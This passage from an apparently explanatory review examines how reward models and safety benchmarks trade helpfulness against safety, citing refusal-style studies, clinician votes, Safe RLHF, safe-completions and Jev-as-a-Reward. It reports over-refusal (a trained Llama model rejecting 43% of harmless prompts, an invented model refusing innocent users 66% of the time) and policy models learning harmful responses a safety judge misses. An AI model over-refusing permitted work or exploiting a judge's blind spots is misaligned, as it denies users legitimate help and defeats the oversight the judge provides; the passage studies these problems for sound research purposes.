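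GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question:

- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and doesn't mention that it is holding anything back
- full compliance

In the first part of the study, 480 people in the United States played the users for 20 of the questions. Each rated eight responses on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 ratings per scale. The table shows how far each style's average rating fell below that of full compliance.

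| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 |

The researchers then had six models score the five styles with no stated purpose, an innocent purpose and a malicious purpose. Five were reward models: Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2.5. The sixth was GPT-4o, acting as a judge.

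For the neutral questions, the models typically favoured full or partial compliance, but switched to direct or explained refusals when the user had a malicious purpose. A test that always labels the refusal as the right choice would count the models' preference for answering innocent users as a failure.

The models agreed less on a second set, 440 questions from CASE-Bench that look harmful but can be harmless in context. QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the purpose of the request, while the others ranked it lower. Ranking it first in the malicious cases may be a less serious failure than it looks. GPT-4o's instructions defined full compliance as an answer that maintains ethical standards, so these answers may be milder than the harmful ones in RewardBench.

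The reward models' scores also differed from the participants' preferences. Partial compliance was the participants' favourite alternative to a full answer, but the reward models often scored it lowest of the four. When the purpose was malicious, several gave their highest score to direct refusal, the style participants liked least.

That second disagreement is poor evidence against the reward models. Participants preferred full compliance even when playing someone with malicious aims, and a person acting as a blackmailer has an obvious reason to find a refusal unhelpful. The purpose they were given explained only 0.04% of the variation in their ratings of ethical appropriateness, compared with 21.9% for response style. Training on such ratings would teach a model to satisfy users with malicious aims.

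The low scores for partial compliance are more troubling when the user is innocent, because the reward models then undervalue a safe response that people find useful. But Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as deliberately vague, so a user may believe the answer is complete. A response that gives general information and explains what it leaves out would avoid this, but the study didn't test that combination.

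### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

In medicine, the unsafe response is often a confident wrong answer to a legitimate question. *Preferred, Not Safer*, from August 2026, draws on 26,804 preference votes by at least 736 clinicians, who also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A clinically meaningful failure was indicated by 22% of harmlessness ratings on shorter case descriptions and 37% on longer ones. Refusals made up only about 5% or less of the answers in every group the paper reports, so a test based on refusals would miss most of the danger.

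The 19.8% of votes that showed no safety advantage came from 5,168 comparisons with complete data. That share includes ties, so it is not a reversal rate. A clinician who picks the clearer of two equally safe answers still ranks safety first, as a lexicographic ranking requires. On harmlessness, the preferred answer did worse in 4.0% of votes and tied in 42.0%. On accuracy, it did worse in 2.1% and tied in 36.9%.

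The votes still reflect more than safety. In a statistical model of the clinicians' choices, length, clarity and completeness fitted slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 against 0.551, where higher means a better fit). All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the two, so the groups overlap heavily. The paper treats completeness as a surface feature, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous.

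To produce a safer ranking of language models, the researchers flip a clinician's vote whenever the rejected answer has a higher rating for harmlessness or accuracy. This rule gives safety strict priority, but if one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful, it overturns the vote whichever answer the clinician chose. When safety has several parts, strict priority also requires ranking those parts.

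### Explanations that have to mention a stereotype

A safe and accurate response can also contain offensive material. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of why social media posts are hateful. One post is a joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. To explain why the joke is offensive, a response has to state the stereotype linking race to unemployment.

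Four language models wrote three explanations for each of 30,899 posts. For the first, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also saw people's judgement of whether the post was offensive. For the third, it saw the target group and the implied stereotype as well. People then ranked the explanations of 200 posts by how faithfully they captured each post's meaning.

For offensive posts, annotators preferred the explanation informed by the stereotype to the one informed only by the offensiveness label in 59% of comparisons. ArmoRM preferred it in 28%, and another reward model, URM, in 23%. Annotators were clearly divided, so no reward model should favour the fuller explanation every time, but ArmoRM strongly favoured the other one.

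ArmoRM tended to score these fuller explanations higher when a separate classifier rated the wording inoffensive (a correlation of 0.45) and lower when the sentiment was negative (−0.40). This is consistent with ArmoRM penalizing sensitive language, but the correlations don't show which of its 19 objectives is responsible.

Vecchi and colleagues then built a model that keeps ArmoRM's separate scores but learns new weights for them. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, the new ones depend on the scores of the explanation itself. The new model preferred the stereotype-informed explanation in 79% of comparisons, so the separate scores contained enough information to change the order, and the weights were at least part of the problem. But the researchers trained the model to favour the fuller explanations, and 79% is well above the annotators' 59%, so the model may now reward stereotypes that readers find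 unnecessary.

### What developers say they want

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version is organised around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those consequences are a matter of degree, even if the boundaries are strict.

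OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent, not safety, its foundational value. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults, which users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains the structure that the October version inherited. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the "chain of command", which determines whose instructions take priority. The model must therefore refuse to help a user make a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the default policy against abuse.

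A safety head trained to detect insults might score a good roast as unsafe, and a lexicographic ranking would then place a polite refusal above it, even though OpenAI doesn't want that refusal. OpenAI's policy is closer to a threshold ranking, with strict limits on some conduct and room for judgement elsewhere. The company also describes the meaning of "helpful and safe" as "extremely context-dependent".

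In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec line by line and finds the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. Mowshowitz also notes that the five values often conflict. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Safety in that sense is about human control of the AI, which a score for harmful content in a single response doesn't measure.

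Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A tester can turn a rule such as "never help make a bomb" into labels fairly directly, but labeling for good character is harder and would probably require people to judge each case in context.

### Labelling safety in context

A tester can make the correct label depend on context by asking each question twice, once with an innocent purpose and once with a malicious one, as Zheng and colleagues did. The two candidate responses, an answer and a refusal, stay the same. The reward model should score the answer higher when the purpose is innocent and the refusal higher when it is malicious. The table gives invented results for two reward models on 200 such questions.

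| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right order for both purposes | 160 | 60 |
| Refusal first both times | 10 | 130 |
| Answer first both times | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong order for both purposes | 5 | 2 |
| **Reversal rate** (malicious purpose, answer wins) | 15% | 5% |
| **Over-refusal rate** (innocent purpose, refusal wins) | 7.5% | 66% |

On reversals alone, model B looks three times as safe. The over-refusal rate shows that it mostly prefers refusals whoever is asking.

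The two rates also show whether a model uses the context. A model that ignores the stated purpose gives the same order both times, so it is wrong exactly once per question and its two rates add up to 100%. Model A's add up to 22.5% and model B's to 71%. The tester should still report the rates separately, because a harmful answer and a needless refusal are rarely equally bad, so the sum doesn't measure overall quality.

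Annotators need to see the user's stated purpose when they label a response. They should also mark whether the response endorses offensive content or only explains it, and whether a refusal would leave the user in danger. Without that last label, the test would list a refusal as the safe response to the heart attack question.

But users can lie about their purpose. A reward model that treats every innocent explanation as true would favour a full answer for anyone who claims to be a student. The test therefore needs a separate group of requests, such as those for detailed bomb-making instructions, where the full answer counts as unsafe whatever the user says. In this group, any reversal is an error under OpenAI's hard rules, and a stated innocent purpose shouldn't raise the reversal rate.

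## Does the ranking hold once a language model is trained on the reward?

A reward model that ranks every conflict pair in a test correctly can still produce an unsafe policy model. Training moves the policy toward the responses that score highest, including responses that no test pair contained. The result also depends on how far apart two scores are, but a pair test records only which one is higher.

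A formula in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* captures both effects. Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible policy model then gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take β = 1 and a starting model that writes a safe response and an unsafe one equally often. If the safe response scores 0.1 points higher, the trained model writes it 52% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. Both reward models would pass a pair test.

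Suppose the starting model writes a certain unsafe response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 15 points above everything else. Since e^15 is about 3.3 million, a model trained to the optimum would write that response about three times as often as all others combined. A tester who sampled a few thousand responses from the starting model would probably never have seen it. Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction.

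### One reward can raise or lower safety

For a small training step, Yining Lu and Meng Jiang derived a rule that links the change in each objective to the combined score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that, for safety,

change in average safety ≈ step size × covariance of safety and combined score.

The covariance is positive when responses with higher combined scores tend to be safer. It is calculated over the responses the policy model currently writes, weighted by how often it writes each one.

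If the model writes only two different responses to a prompt, the rule agrees with a pair test, and safety rises when the combined score puts the safer response first. With more responses, the result also depends on how often the model writes each one. In the serial-killer example from the first section, equal weights give the criminology summary 14 points, the full answer 12 and the bare refusal 11. Training on this reward lowers safety if the model splits its responses evenly between the full answer and the bare refusal (covariance −2), but raises it if the even split is between the full answer and the summary (covariance +2.5).

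For a weighted sum h + w·s, the covariance works out as Cov(s, h) + w·Var(s), so average safety rises when

w > −Cov(s, h) / Var(s).

If the model writes all four responses in that example equally often, the weight has to exceed about 1.03 for training to make the model safer on average. Ranking all four lexicographically requires a weight above 3. A reward can therefore misrank some conflict pairs and still increase a model's average safety.

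A tester can apply this rule by sampling responses from the policy model before training, having independent raters score their safety, and calculating the covariance between those scores and the reward. The tester would have to repeat the check during training, because the mix of responses changes and the covariance can change sign.

Lu and Jiang also compared nine ways of weighting objectives, mostly on tasks unrelated to safety. They looked for "cross-objective interference", in which one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. On maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. A newer Qwen3 model, trained with the same rewards and procedure, usually improved on all three objectives. The same reward can therefore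 help one policy model and harm another, and testing the reward model alone can't show this.

The covariance doesn't explain every decline. Accuracy often fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. This may be because the rule describes a single small training step, while training takes hundreds of steps.

These experiments provide little evidence about safety. Lu and Jiang found no interference on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but they measured harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, and the starting model already scored 0.999 out of 1. The classifier could have scored politely worded instructions for burglary just as highly. They measured helpfulness by word count, capped at 120 words.

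### Safe RLHF with fixed and changing weights

Safe RLHF gives more direct evidence on how the exchange rate affects a trained model. In 2023, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, the share of its responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The model also became more helpful. In human comparisons, it gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo rating scale. On the usual version of that scale, those gains correspond to beating the starting model in about 89% and 80% of comparisons. So a compensatory training signal didn't prevent a large improvement in safety. That improvement wasn't due only to how the scores were combined, because from the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still drew harmful responses and added them to the training data.

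To isolate the effect of the changing weight, Dai and colleagues trained models that each used one of seven fixed weights on cost, and had GPT-4 compare each model with Alpaca-7B.

| Fixed weight on cost | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | Favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 or 2 | More balanced, but smaller gains than with the changing weight |
| 5, 10 or 100 | Favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

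The exchange rate clearly matters, and none of the seven fixed rates matched the changing one. But another fixed rate might. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that, under certain conditions, for any given limit on average cost there is a fixed rate, λ, that gives the best policy. Dai and colleagues may have missed a good value, for instance between 2 and 5. Alternatively, a changing rate may help because real training never reaches the theoretical optimum and needs different rates early and late.

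In the experiments of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a fixed weight worked roughly as the theory predicts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest combined score was selected. At a weight of about 0.6, the selected responses just met the limit on average cost. At lower weights, average cost exceeded the limit, and higher weights reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. The 0.6 figure applies only to that reward model and cost model, whose scales differ from Safe RLHF's.

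None of these results shows what happened in individual conflict pairs. In the 2.45% of responses that were still harmful after Safe RLHF, a high reward may have outweighed a correctly scored cost, or the cost model may have missed the harm.

The choice of judge can also hide a trade-off. In the Llama experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were nearly the same at cost weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0, although Safe RLHF's public cost model measured a large drop in harm. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from Safe RLHF's two models. Both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings seem to have largely measured overall quality. The low correlation doesn't prove that Safe RLHF's models were right, but it means they could register a gain on one goal and a loss on the other.

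### Training on helpfulness times safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports two comparisons between OpenAI's product reward and refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse. One was a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3, which OpenAI had given refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, a later and generally more capable model trained on the product reward.

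Reviewers outside OpenAI compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing the company's safety policy. The table shows the share of responses they judged safe and how often they found each model's response more helpful. The helpfulness figures leave out ties.

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
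| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The safe-completion models were therefore much more helpful and at least as safe. An automatic grader found a similar pattern on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and stayed about the same on others. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain probably reflects better refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information or alternatives scores 2 or 3.

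The failures that remained were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. We would expect this from the product formula, since it is lenient only towards borderline violations.

That leniency may explain why the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the additional failures were mostly minor. Helpfulness may have outweighed some borderline violations, as the formula allows.

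The experiments don't show that the multiplication caused any of these effects, because OpenAI also changed an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from examples to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. The comparison was with refusal training, so it also doesn't show whether a weighted sum or a threshold would have done better.

### When a safety judge supplies the reward

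Even if helpfulness can't outweigh safety, training can still reward harm that the safety score misses. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus that probability, so helpfulness didn't affect it.

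Before training, Lee and colleagues compared Jev's judgments with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe, but never confidently flagged a harmless response as harmful. Training a model against a judge with this pattern of errors can reward the model for harmful responses that the judge misses.

During training, a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, estimated how much harm Jev missed. In the main Llama run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses to harmful prompts. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell proportionally less, from 1.48% to 0.54%, so they made up a larger share of the remaining harmful responses. By Qwen3Guard's estimate, they declined in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, but the decline was statistically clear in only seven.

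The results were worse when Lee and colleagues turned the same judge's output into a yes-or-no reward, with 1 point for any probability of harm below 50% and 0 otherwise. In two Llama runs, confidently passed harm rose from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. Under this reward, a response with a 45% probability of harm gets the same score as one with 5%, so training doesn't favor the safer one. Both versions of the reward could score perfectly on a test that paired clear refusals with clearly harmful answers.

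A standard safety benchmark wouldn't have exposed the problem either. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share of attempts that produced harmful content fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% with the yes-or-no reward.

Human labels suggest that Qwen3Guard overstated the harm. Annotators reviewed 60 responses from late in training that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and their final labels marked only 13.3% as harmful. The figure is 33.3% if a response counts as harmful when either annotator said so. The annotators agreed only weakly (kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they never both marked a confidently passed response as harmful. Much of the remaining harm may therefore be borderline.

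Other judges missed many of the same harmful responses as Jev. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had passed before training. If Llama-Guard-3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have passed about three. Jev also confidently passed ten late responses that the final human label marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. Ten is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to rely on a second AI judge to check a policy model trained on the first.

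Training on safety alone also made the models less useful. On general instructions, responses from the two main Llama models won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the starting model's. Lee and colleagues then added a helpfulness score for harmless and general prompts, which raised these win rates to 59% and 53%. On HarmBench, these models gave harmful content in only 1.7% and 3.3% of attempts. The Qwen models also improved, but still lost to their starting model. One of the two Llama models still over-refused, rejecting 43% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, up from 29% before training.

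### How well reward-model tests predict the result

Developers could still use benchmark scores despite these problems if the scores reliably predicted how a trained model behaves. Liu and colleagues tested this for RM-Bench with four reward models and the policy models trained on them. RM-Bench scores correlated with the policy models' performance on maths, code and safety tasks at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench scores.

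These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, or four models in three subjects. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, too wide to show that either benchmark is the better predictor. The true uncertainty is larger because all 12 points come from the same four models. The correlations also pool the three subjects, so they don't show how well a safety score predicts safety.

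Later results are no more encouraging for simple accuracy as a predictor of how well the trained model performs. Malik and colleagues trained policy models on eight strong reward models that were closely matched to the policy model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained models' average results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy model. The correlation across the eight is about −0.2, which is compatible with no relationship because the trained models hardly differed.

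*R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of language models trained on their rewards. For a score that also covered the soundness of the reasoning, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. Some of the reward models came from R-Align's own method, which trains for sound reasoning, so the relationship may be weaker for other reward models. The work doesn't focus on safety.

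*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial explanation for these weak correlations. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors do little harm in training and a few help. Measures that weight each error by its expected effect on training usually predicted results better, though the correlation could still be weak. A reversal rate has the same problem as accuracy, because it counts a harmful response that the policy model would almost never write as heavily as one it writes often.

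*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on it. Its benchmark predicted that quality better than other benchmarks did, but it tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, not whether they put safety first.

For safety, the closest evidence comes from an October 2026 experiment in *CleanRM*, which trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with and without methods for correcting noisy labels, then used each one to train two language models. Every correction method produced safer language models than the uncorrected data did. On one safety test, CleanRM's own method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.287 to about 0.515. Correcting safety labels can therefore make the trained language model safer, but the comparison doesn't show how much a given fall in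 the reversal rate would improve safety. It also uses only safety scores, so some of the gain could come from the models refusing more often.
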